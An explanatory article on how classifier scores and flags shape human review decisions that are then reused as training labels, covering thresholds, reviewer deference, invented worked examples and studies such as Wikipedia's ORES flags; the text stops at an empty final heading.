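# Feedback loops when classifier-influenced decisions become training labels

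## How review decisions become training labels

Institutions that must judge more material than their staff can read often use a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to do part of the work. Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and AI developers use them to find conversations that break theirs. Developers train a classifier on examples that people have already judged, and past review decisions are a large source of these examples. But once a classifier is in use, it influences later review decisions. The next classifier trained on those decisions learns partly from the first, and can learn its errors as if they were reviewers' judgments. Engineers call this a feedback loop.

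### Scores, thresholds and labels

A label is the verdict attached to an example, here either "violation" or "acceptable". To train a classifier, developers give a learning program many labelled examples and let it adjust until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* explains that platforms can do this for content that breaks the law as well as for content that breaks their own policies. A conventional classifier never receives the policy text, so it learns about the policy only through the labels.

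The classifier gives each new item a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the item is to break the policy. To turn scores into decisions, the institution has to choose a threshold and the action to take when a score reaches it. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) write the simplest rule as $d = 1$ if and only if $\hat{y} \geq \bar{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the score, $\bar{y}$ is the threshold and $d$ is the decision to act.

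The choice of threshold strongly affects how many comments are flagged. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tests language models as labellers of comments under news articles. Using its own standard for "toxic", the model Haiku flagged 22.3 percent of about 1.25 million comments. It caught 65.1 percent of the comments that the reference labels counted as toxic and wrongly flagged 18.8 percent of the rest. Those rates imply that the reference labels marked only about 8 percent of the comments as toxic, so Haiku flagged nearly three times as many. The study therefore also tests settings in which a labeller flags exactly as many comments as the reference labels do.

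Large platforms usually need more than one threshold because they can do more than two things with an item. At Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, for example, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Deletion without a person is an automatic decision. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) extended automatic deletion to all types of violation but reserved it for posts with an "extremely high likelihood of violation". The review band is the range of scores below that level, where a person decides. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of bullying, where the technology's prediction may be uncertain because so much depends on the relationship between the people involved. The post then goes to reviewers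 with the right language and subject knowledge. An item in the review band may carry a flag, a mark showing the reviewer that its score passed a threshold.

### One round, with invented numbers

Suppose an AI assistant answers 100,000 medical questions every week. Its developer's policy allows general medical information but forbids individual dosing advice, meaning advice to a particular person on how much of a drug to take. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly forbid customers from building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. All the numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

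| What happens to the answer | Answers | Violations | Acceptable | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked automatically | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Flagged and reviewed | 8,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 37.5% |
| Released unreviewed | 90,000 | 900 | 89,100 | 1% |
| All answers | 100,000 | 5,700 | 94,300 | 5.7% |

The columns for violations and acceptable answers show what trained reviewers would find if they applied the policy to all 100,000 answers without using a classifier. The developer sees only the scores, its own automatic actions, and its reviewers' decisions on 8,000 answers.

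During the week, the classifier scores each answer as it arrives. The system blocks the 2,000 answers with the highest scores before any user reads them. It flags the next 8,000 and queues them for reviewers, who mark each one as a violation or as acceptable. The other 90,000 go out to users. The system then stores every answer with its score and its outcome. (An older Anthropic page, *Data input controls and audit*, gives a retention period of seven years for trust and safety classification scores.) At the end of the week, engineers complete one retraining round by training a new classifier on the stored data to replace the old one.

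The engineers must decide what to record for the 92,000 answers that nobody read. They record the 2,000 blocked answers as violations, including the 200 that were fine. Neither option for the 90,000 released answers is good. If the engineers record them all as acceptable, they teach the next classifier that 900 violations are acceptable. If they leave them out, the training set shrinks to 10,000 answers, 48 percent of which are true violations, compared with 5.7 percent of all the answers the assistant produces.

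"Every time reviewers make a decision, we use that information to train our technology," Meta states in its account of how it prioritises content, updated in November 2024. Meta also says it moved reviewers away from posts that users had reported, partly because many decisions on those posts "weren't that useful for improving our enforcement technology". The demand for training data therefore had some influence on what reviewers saw. Meta now decides what people review first mainly by how likely a post is to violate its rules, how severe the violation would be and how fast the post is spreading. It has since begun replacing reviewers with language models trained on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Smaller developers also plan to train on review decisions. *CoPE* (2025),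 which presents a compact language model for labelling content, proposes that later versions use moderators' feedback, users' appeals and moderation decisions.

All of that concerns content moderation, and less public information is available about AI behaviour. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists conversations flagged for violating its usage policy among the sources of its training data. An earlier version of the company's *Privacy Policy* allowed it to train models for its trust and safety team on conversations flagged for review. These statements show that flags help select training material at one large AI developer, but not that reviewers' verdicts on the flagged conversations become the labels, a step taken for granted in the medical example.

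### The recorded label and the unaided judgement

The recorded label is the verdict in the store, however it got there. A reviewer may have thought hard about the answer, glanced at the flag and agreed with it, or never seen the answer at all. The unaided judgement is what a trained reviewer would decide under the policy without any classifier output. Nobody learns the unaided judgement for most items, and training uses the recorded label as though the two were the same.

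Some designers distinguish the recorded label from a careful reviewer's judgement. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that decides new items by comparing them with a library of old cases. Cases from live operation accumulate in a log that can feed the library. At irregular intervals, moderators sample the log, judge the cases again under the current policy, and measure how often their judgement agrees with the recorded label. A label can also become wrong because the policy has changed, even if it matched a careful reviewer's judgement a year earlier.

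Some tools are designed to collect training labels as people use them. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025) describes a tool for monitoring Telegram, in which users see the classifier's label beside each message and can give feedback on it. The tool stores this feedback with the original classification, building what its designers call a gold-standard dataset for refining and evaluating the model. The feedback consists of assisted labels, which people give after seeing the classifier's output, rather than blind labels, which they give without seeing it. This is convenient because users label messages during work they were already doing, but a dataset of assisted labels cannot be used to measure how much the classifier's output influenced them.

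Labels that record whether an answer was acceptable can't be checked against later events. Lending labels can, up to a point, because a bank that grants a loan eventually learns whether the borrower repaid it, whatever its staff believed. No later event reveals whether an answer on paracetamol for children counted as "individual" dosing advice. Learning that the answer helped or harmed the child wouldn't settle the question, because a harmless answer can break the policy and a harmful one can comply with it.

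The policy text does not close the gap either. Written rules are rarely enough by themselves, as *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) observes, and institutions often interpret them through prior decisions. The loop is therefore tighter than it first appears, because past decisions partly determine what a rule requires as well as providing evidence of it. Evaluation also relies on human judgement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes comparing a new system's decisions with those of the company's "most experienced reviewers" before the system makes real enforcement decisions. This is probably the best yardstick available, but it is still a comparison with people's judgement. Unaided judgement serves as the reference point throughout this subject for the same reason. Reviewers disagree and make mistakes, so their unaided judgement is no substitute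 for truth, but it does not depend on the classifier under test.

### Why errors that follow the classifier are worse than noise

All large sets of labels contain errors, but classifiers trained on them can still work well. The errors become a problem when they are related to the classifier's own output.

Take some recognisable kind of answer, and let $p$ be the share of such answers that reviewers would call violations unaided. Now suppose that reviewers slip at random and record the wrong verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answer. The recorded share of violations is then

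$$(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 5 percent, a kind of answer with a true share of 80 percent shows up in the store at 77 percent, and one with a true share of 20 percent shows up at 23 percent. Both shares move towards one half but neither crosses it, so a classifier trained on enough of these labels will still rank the first kind above the second.

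Random noise can still do serious harm. Violations are rare in the medical example, so if reviewers labelled all 100,000 answers with a 5 percent error rate, they would record 4,715 acceptable answers as violations alongside 5,415 real ones, and almost half of the recorded violations would be wrong. A known remedy is to have three reviewers judge each answer independently and use the majority decision, which reduces the error rate from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent.

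Collecting more data does not correct label errors that come from the classifier itself. For example, some answers quote the standard dose printed on a package leaflet. Suppose reviewers would call only 20 percent of these answers violations, since most give general information, but the classifier scores nearly all of them above the blocking threshold. The system blocks them and stores them as violations, so the recorded share of violations is close to 100 percent. Next week's leaflet answers get the same treatment. Using three reviewers does not help either if none of them sees the answers or if all three copy the classifier's flag. Engineers usually test the new classifier on stored examples held back from training, but those examples have the same label errors. The classifier therefore agrees with the labels almost perfectly on leaflet answers, and engineers can mistake this agreement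 for accuracy.

### Where the loop belongs

Pagan and colleagues treat a decision system as a chain of parts and ask which part the decision feeds back into. They use the notation of control theory, in which a system whose output returns as input is "closed-loop" and one whose output does not is "open-loop". Their answer is a classification with five entries:

- In a sampling feedback loop the decision changes who turns up next time. Non-native speakers whom a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it, and their speech disappears from its data.
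- In an individual feedback loop it changes the people themselves, as when recommended articles shift a reader's opinions.
- In a feature feedback loop it changes what the system can observe about a person. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score.
- In an outcome feedback loop it changes the result that the system was trying to predict. A bank that expects a default charges more interest, and the higher interest makes default more likely.
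- In an ML model feedback loop ("ML" for machine learning) it changes the data used to train or test the next model. A lender learns about repayment only from the people to whom it lent.

The loop from review decisions to training labels is what Pagan and colleagues call an ML model feedback loop. Under their definition, a system that adds each item and its label to the dataset regardless of the decision has memory but no such loop, however often the engineers retrain. For example, if reviewers judged all 100,000 medical answers without seeing a score, the developer could train a new classifier on the results every week without the classifier's errors feeding back into its training data. The definition includes test data as well as training data, so it also covers the misleading agreement on leaflet answers.

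One part of the present subject fits less neatly. When a reviewer copies a flag, the answer still enters the store, but with a different label from the one it would otherwise have had. That is close in mechanism to the outcome loop, with the difference that the bank's interest rate changes a real event, whereas the flag changes only a verdict. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen describe the general possibility in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), where they include annotators swayed by their own use of AI models among the sources of feedback loops. (A broader term, performative prediction, covers any case in which a model's predictions alter the data that later models meet, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, explain.)

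In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, errors from bad initial labels eventually faded, but errors were permanent when the model's decisions influenced the labels. The simulated platform recommended a single item to 1,000 users in two groups, one more interested in it than the other. In one run, they trained the first model on labels so noisy that it predicted 0.5 for everybody, and then let it learn only from users who received the recommendation. Its errors faded quickly for the more interested group. They lasted much longer for the other group, because few of its members received the recommendation and so few produced data. In another run, the model started out unbiased, but each decision raised or lowered the user's probability of clicking by 20 percent. The errors grew until predictions settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. The modellers chose the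 parameters themselves and a click is not a policy verdict, so the result illustrates a mechanism but is little help in estimating its size in any review system.

The classifier can influence the labels in a review system through deference, attention and missing review. Deference occurs when reviewers who see the score or flag adopt it in place of the judgement they would have made unaided, which could affect any of the 8,000 reviewed answers. Flags also steer reviewers' attention towards some items, and some parts of an item, so that they miss violations elsewhere. Review is missing when the system blocks or releases an answer without a person looking at it, as happens to 92,000 answers a week in the example. The store then holds either the classifier's own verdict or no label for that answer.

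## When reviewers follow the classifier's score

Reviewers read only the 8,000 answers in the review band, out of 100,000 medical answers in the example, and they know that the classifier flagged each one. This arrangement is common. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of how to protect moderators from the hate speech they read, describes services in which software flags posts and moderators verify the flags. The institution relies on reviewers to correct the classifier, so the labels they record are less useful the more often they follow its score instead.

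### Why people adopt a verdict they can see

Two tendencies described by psychologists, anchoring and automation bias, can lead reviewers to follow a classifier's score. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information one receives, so a reviewer who sees a score of 0.9 before reading an answer judges it more harshly than one who sees 0.6. Automation bias means trusting an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence. It leads to commission errors, in which people accept a wrong suggestion, such as by copying a mistaken flag, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not point it out.

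Both tendencies affect experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the professionals estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the second answers, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44. The experts relied less on the AI's estimate when it was poor, but they still moved towards it.

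The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. Half the images had a ten-second countdown, and the weight was 0.48 for those images and 0.41 for the rest. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies of time pressure have had conflicting results, and that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a clock on the screen. The pressure on moderators probably also comes more from the number of cases in their queue.

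Some of the influence is sensible. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their rating of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their first judgment; the two reasons were about equally common. A flag is also evidence of a violation. In the medical example, 37.5 percent of flagged answers break the policy, compared with 5.7 percent of all answers, so a reviewer in doubt has some reason to lean towards "violation".

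Relying on the classifier's flag becomes a problem when the reviewer's verdict is also used as a training label. If the reviewer only had to decide what happens to that answer, relying on the flag could be good practice.

### The deference rate

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $d$, the deference rate, be the share of cases in which a reviewer copies the classifier's verdict instead of judging unaided. Let $u$ be the unaided rate, the share of some kind of answer that reviewers would mark as a violation without seeing the flag. For flagged answers,

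$$P(\text{labelled violation}) = d + (1-d)u.$$

The first term covers the cases in which the reviewer copies the flag, and the second covers the rest.

The counts of 3,000 violations and 5,000 acceptable answers in the review band assume careful review. Reviewers working through a queue make mistakes, so suppose that, unaided, they mark 90 percent of the violating answers and 10 percent of the acceptable ones as violations. With $d = 0.3$, these rates become $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 93$ percent and $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 37$ percent.

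| Answers in the review band | Number | Labelled violation, blind | Labelled violation, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,790 |
| Acceptable | 5,000 | 500 | 1,850 |
| All | 8,000 | 3,200 (40%) | 4,640 (58%) |

When reviewers defer to the classifier, they correctly record 90 more violations but also wrongly record 1,350 more acceptable answers as violations. The second number is much larger because deference adds $d(1-u)$ to the rate at which reviewers record violations, and this term is large only where they would otherwise have disagreed with the flag. The share of recorded violations that are really acceptable answers rises from 16 to 40 percent.

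These labels also make the classifier look better than it is. Engineers often judge a classifier by its precision, the share of the items it flags that are violations. Blind labels would put the precision in the review band at 40 percent, close to the true 37.5 percent. The assisted labels put it at 58 percent for the same classifier.

A majority vote of three reviewers removes most random errors but is much less effective against errors caused by deference to the classifier. On acceptable answers, it cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent if all three judge blind, but only from 37 percent to 31 percent if all three see the flag, even when each decides independently whether to copy it. In practice, there are probably some answers on which every reviewer copies the flag. If reviewers always copy it on the same 30 percent of answers, adding more reviewers cannot bring the error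 rate below 30 percent.

Quality targets can then push $d$ up. Suppose the developer scores reviewers by how often a second reviewer agrees with them. When a reviewer correctly clears an acceptable answer, the second reviewer disagrees 10 percent of the time if working blind, but 37 percent of the time if they also see the flag. Reviewers who care about the target are therefore safer copying the flag, and each one who starts copying makes it safer for the others.

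### Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's experiment

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how suggestions affect labels in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. Their main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators chose all that applied from 20 labels, such as "Employers" or "Family & Friends" as influences on a speaker's health decisions. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

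The control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had picked beforehand. The first saw them in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", and the second saw the same line with a heading that disclosed that the tags came from AI. The third saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the answer form. All three groups were free to disagree with the suggestions.

In the control group, the majority chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 picked. With assistance, the figure was between 81 and 87 percent, depending on the form of assistance. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8 percent in the control group to 38 percent with highlighted labels. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B had a somewhat weaker effect, with majorities choosing 65 percent of its labels.

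The researchers then used each set of human labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer might when testing a classifier. They used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of the labels in the reference set that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the increase came entirely from the change in the human labels. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

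Large changes in individual labels don't show up in the averages. By majority vote, reviewers working unaided found only 4 excerpts in which a speaker based a health decision on data, while reviewers who saw the suggestions found 19. A health department using the second set of labels would get quite a different picture of why people chose vaccination.

Assistance did not save time. Annotators spent 54 seconds on each excerpt without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. The assisted groups also had to answer a question rating the suggestions, which may account for part of the difference, so the experiment doesn't show that assistance slows people down. The assisted annotators reported more confidence in their work. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as the control group, so inattention is an unlikely explanation.

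Schroeder and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence and that the task was deliberately ambiguous. They leave the effect of different pay incentives to future work. The control group's labels are not a gold standard, since unaided annotators often disagreed with one another. The experiment therefore shows that the labels moved a long way towards the model, but not how many of them became worse. Judgments about whether an AI's answer is acceptable can be just as ambiguous, but these annotators labelled excerpts of people talking about vaccines, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

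Annotators on any review team will agree more often when they all see the same suggestion, whether or not it is right. Researchers commonly treat agreement among annotators as a sign that labels are reliable, but it is a weaker sign in this case.

### Flags, numbers, suggested labels and pre-filled answers

Displays differ in how much they reveal and how much work it takes to disagree with them. A reviewer who sees a bare flag learns only that the score passed a threshold, and still has to work out which rule the answer might break. A number can convey doubt, but reviewers may misread it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) showed students an AI's verdict on X-ray images with a certainty percentage, where 0 percent meant that the score lay exactly on the threshold. They acknowledge that students may have taken a low percentage to mean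 that the AI was almost certainly wrong. A suggested label gives the reviewer a specific conclusion to accept or refute. A reviewer who sees a pre-filled answer accepts it by doing nothing and has to act to disagree.

Schroeder and colleagues found some support for the expectation that pre-filled answers produce the most deference. Unanimous verdicts were most common with highlighted labels, but majority verdicts differed by only six points across the three forms. Requiring people to enter corrections does not seem to help much either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked entries that an AI had made in tables of emissions data. Those who had to enter corrections were 68 percent accurate, compared with 66 percent for the others.

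A larger difference appeared when the display stopped recommending one answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 450 people in Germany on a task close to content moderation. Participants looked through an invented social media feed and were asked to report illegal posts under the right provision of German criminal law, with a bonus for correct reports. One group saw a single provision highlighted with a short rationale, and another saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each assisted participant reported one post for which the AI was right and one for which it was wrong.

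When the AI was wrong, 46 percent of those who saw the highlighted provision chose correctly, compared with 74 percent of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was right, the figures were 86.7 and 82 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, the highlighted provision produces more correct reports only if the AI errs in fewer than about one case in seven. In the review band of the medical example, the flag is wrong for five answers in eight. However, participants who saw the arguments took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision against 204, and were no less inclined to demand severe action such as removal.

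Participants in that experiment were ordinary users, and professional reviewers might be harder to sway. The best-known test with professionals is a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The suggestions came from the researchers, who presented them as the output of a new AI product.

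The deference model allows a rough comparison between these two experiments. If people judge a share $a$ of cases correctly when unaided, they are right in $d + (1-d)a$ of cases when the suggestion is right and in $(1-d)a$ of cases when it is wrong, so the difference between these shares is $d$. This assumes that people copy right and wrong suggestions equally often and that the cases are equally hard.

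| Who judged, and what they saw | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, suggested rating | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, suggested rating | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 |
| Very experienced radiologists, suggested rating | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 |
| Lay users, one highlighted provision | 86.7% | 46.0% | 0.41 |
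| Lay users, arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 0.08 |

The invented value of 0.3 in the medical example is well within this range. The estimates for lay users are probably more reliable, because the two posts each person judged were variants of the same case. The estimates for radiologists may be too high if the wrong suggestions happened to fall on difficult mammograms, and the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged trust. Experience clearly helped, but very experienced radiologists still misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

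*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar but smaller advantage for experts in decisions about tutoring. When an AI's label was wrong, tutors gave a wrong answer 66 percent of the time and crowdworkers 75.5 percent. When the AI gave written reasoning and nothing else, the two groups no longer differed significantly. (Language models in the reviewer's role have a related weakness: in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of an older classifier's errors when it judged afresh and 11.3 percent when it also saw the wrong label.)

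### When people reject wrong suggestions

People do reject bad advice, sometimes most of it. The pathologists gave the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own, yet it seldom moved their estimate across a clinically important threshold. One kind of DNA test requires at least 25 percent tumour cells. Experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assisted estimates. In 38 of those 67, about 7 percent of all the assisted estimates, the expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

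That 7 percent is a share of all the estimates, so it is not comparable with the values of $d$ above. It includes estimates where the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, so the rate among cases where an expert could have made this mistake must be higher. But experts who repeat a task after two weeks will change some answers anyway, and no group repeated it without the AI. A review verdict is a yes or a no, so a pull towards the score changes the label only when the reviewer was already fairly close to the line between them. A review band is likely to contain many such cases.

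How wrong the suggestion is also matters. Sekwenz and colleagues used three kinds of error. The most damaging was the near miss, in which the AI proposed a provision close in meaning to the right one, and the least damaging was a legally irrelevant provision. This is bad for label quality because the errors that reviewers catch are the ones that would have been easiest to find later.

People seem less likely to be misled by an AI's answer when they have looked at the material first. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant, which the researchers secretly replaced with a deceptive one in the last round. Accuracy fell to around 20 percent on questions for which people had not watched the relevant part of the video. Where they had watched it, accuracy was only 5 to 9 points lower than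 in the control group. Participants chose whether to watch, so some of this gap may reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't. Annotators in the *WhoSaidIt* project (2026) likewise make a first judgment before they see the model's labels.

*Bias in the Loop* found that the annotators who liked AI least corrected its entries more often, sometimes when the entries were right, but were still more accurate overall because they let fewer errors through. Whether the first three screens contained good or bad suggestions made no difference to how annotators treated the next seven, which suggests that a short run of visible mistakes would not make reviewers more cautious.

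### If the classifier is the better judge

So far copying the classifier has looked like a fault. But reviewers get tired and classifiers don't, and if the classifier is right more often than the reviewers, copying it should improve the labels. The model agrees. Let $c$ be the share of the reviewed items on which the classifier's verdict is right, and $a$ the share on which unaided reviewers are right. The share of correct assisted labels is

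$$dc + (1-d)a,$$

which is greater than $a$ whenever $c$ is greater than $a$.

There is evidence for this reply. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. *WhoSaidIt* reports several cases in which the model found a label that human annotators had missed, for example in a remark that a dish did not look vegetarian.

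However, the condition $c > a$ has to hold for the items that reviewers see, and a classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does. If the classifier in the medical example counts every blocked or flagged answer as a violation and every other answer as acceptable, it classifies 93.9 percent of all 100,000 answers correctly, which beats the reviewers' 90 percent. In the review band, where its scores are least certain, it classifies only 37.5 percent correctly, and with $d = 0.3$ the share of correct labels there falls from 90 to 74 percent.

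Reviewers might defer selectively, copying the flag when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. Even a weaker classifier could then improve the labels. In the review band, unaided reviewers would wrongly clear 300 violations and correctly clear 4,500 acceptable answers. Copying the flag in all these cases would correct the 300 labels but spoil the 4,500. Deference corrects as many labels as it spoils only if reviewers are 15 times as likely to copy the flag on these violations as on these acceptable answers.

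Selectivity varies in practice, and the studies do not settle how strong it is. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-ray images gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy after correct AI feedback and lost 4.8 after incorrect feedback. Students gained about as much but lost twice as much. The pathologists had no such advantage at the 25 percent cutoff, where the AI led them to correct 29 estimates and make 38 correct ones wrong, although it reduced their average error. Whether the AI helped them depends on whether one needs the estimate itself or a yes-or-no verdict, and a review label is a yes-or-no verdict.

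It is harder to find out who is right. Baltay and colleagues had 51 school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis with and without a classifier. The researchers used labels from the same public collection to train the classifier and to grade the students. Accuracy rose from 60.4 to 65.3 percent with the classifier's help. Three radiology readers then judged the same images without seeing the old labels or the classifier's output, and placed 23 of the 50 in an indeterminate grade. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

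Most of the original benefit had come from the 23 images that the readers could not classify, where the classifier steered students towards the collection's label. On the 27 clearer images, the gain was small and about the same under the old and new labels. The readers also often disagreed with each other, and Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the new labels are closer to the truth. They argue that when the same set of labels is used to train an assistant and to score the people using it, the assistant can look most helpful where those labels are most open to dispute. The same can happen in a review system when engineers train a classifier on past decisions and use more of those decisions to test it or the reviewers who use it.

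To use the better-judge argument, then, an institution would need to have a sample of items from the review band judged by people who have not seen the classifier's output and whose judgment it has reason to trust more than its ordinary reviewers'. With those verdicts, it could compare $c$ and $a$ directly and check how often reviewers copy the classifier's verdict when it is right and when it is wrong.

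Justifying deference to the classifier would also require comparing its accuracy with the reviewers' on each kind of answer. A classifier that is more accurate than the reviewers on average may still be wrong about nearly every answer that quotes a package leaflet, and deferring to it would make the labels for those answers worse. A favourable result can also become outdated. If the developer changes its policy on dosing advice, reviewers can apply the new rule the same day, but a conventional classifier keeps applying the old one until someone retrains it on new labels.

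## How flags decide what reviewers examine

Flags affect the recorded labels even if no reviewer copies the classifier's verdict, because reviewers can only find violations in the items they examine. In the medical example, reviewers could judge all 8,000 flagged answers correctly and still miss the 900 violations among the 90,000 released answers. Engineers may then record those violations as acceptable.

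Testing the classifier against these labels would also hide its misses. The store would contain 5,000 recorded violations, made up of the 2,000 blocked answers and the 3,000 that careful reviewers confirmed. The classifier had blocked or flagged all of them, so its recall would appear to be 100 percent. It actually blocked or flagged 4,800 of the 5,700 real violations, which is 84 percent.

### Labels that nobody checked

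An "acceptable" label is called a negative because it records the absence of a violation. It is a clean negative if someone examined the item and found nothing wrong, and a weak negative if it only means that nobody reported a problem.

Weak negatives do most harm when reviewers examine some kinds of item much more than others. Take one kind of answer, and let $p$ be the share that breaks the policy and $e$ the share that reviewers examine. Suppose they judge everything they examine correctly, and violations are as common among the examined answers as among the rest. The recorded share of violations is then $ep$, and the share of "acceptable" labels that are wrong is

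$$\frac{(1-e)p}{1-ep}.$$

Suppose some users ask for a dose through a story about a character of a certain age and weight, and 30 percent of the answers break the policy. The classifier was trained on few such answers and flags only 5 percent of them, so the recorded share of violations is 1.5 percent. It flags every answer about overdoses, so the recorded share for those matches the true share, 10 percent. A classifier trained on these labels will treat overdose answers as riskier, although the story answers are three times as likely to break the policy. About 29 percent of the story answers stored as acceptable are violations.

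### Wikipedia's flags

Wikipedia volunteers check one another's edits after they go live and undo, or revert, the ones that damage an article. In *ORES*, Halfaker and Geiger (2020) describe a scoring service of the same name that estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging. They calculate that volunteers reviewing ten edits a minute would need 483 hours a day to check the 290,000 edits saved daily in all languages. A reasonably good classifier could cut this work by 90 percent by selecting the edits to check.

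Flags save reviewers work only if most edits go unflagged. One setting for English Wikipedia flags about 12 percent of edits and catches 75 percent of the damaging ones. About 22 percent of the flagged edits are damaging. These rates imply that about 1 percent of the unflagged edits are also damaging, much like the released answers in the medical example.

The RCFilters tool displays the results as coloured marks in the list of recent changes. It labels suspect edits "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging", and shows only the upper two levels by default. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) measured how these flags affected reverts in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

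Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so comparing the two groups' revert rates would not isolate the effect of the flag. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. If the threshold is 0.50, an edit scored 0.51 is flagged and an edit scored 0.49 is not, although the two are about equally likely to be damaging. Without flags, the revert rate should rise smoothly with the score, so a sudden jump at the threshold is probably the effect of the flag.

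TeBlunthuis and colleagues used edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold and left out edits by bots. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. For each level they fitted the model

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha_w + \alpha_1(s-c) + \tau F + \alpha_2(s-c)F,$$

where $P$ is the probability of a revert, $s$ is the score, $c$ is the threshold, and $F$ is 1 for a flagged edit and 0 for any other. The term $\alpha_w$ allows each language edition its own baseline, $\alpha_1$ is the slope below the threshold, and $\alpha_2$ is the change in slope above it. The effect of the flag is $\tau$, the jump in the log-odds of a revert. It was 1.23 at the lowest level and 0.41 at the highest. The table shows what the model implies for revert rates in English Wikipedia.

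| Level of flag | Edits by | Reverted, just below threshold | Reverted, just above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | All editors | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered editors | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered editors | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | All editors | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered editors | 33.5% | 50.2% |
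| Likely damaging | Registered editors | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Very likely damaging | All editors | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

The figures for the highest level are the least certain because bots on some editions automatically revert edits that cross that threshold. At the two lower levels, flags made a larger difference to registered editors. Patrollers, the volunteers who check recent changes, seldom reverted these editors' unflagged edits.

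For registered editors, the revert rate nearly triples at the "likely damaging" threshold, while the share of edits that are damaging hardly changes. Whatever caused it, a jump of this size means that reverts are poor training labels near the threshold. If the extra reverts were deserved, patrollers left at least about two thirds of the damaging edits just below the threshold in place; if not, the flag led them to undo many good edits.

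### Attention or persuasion

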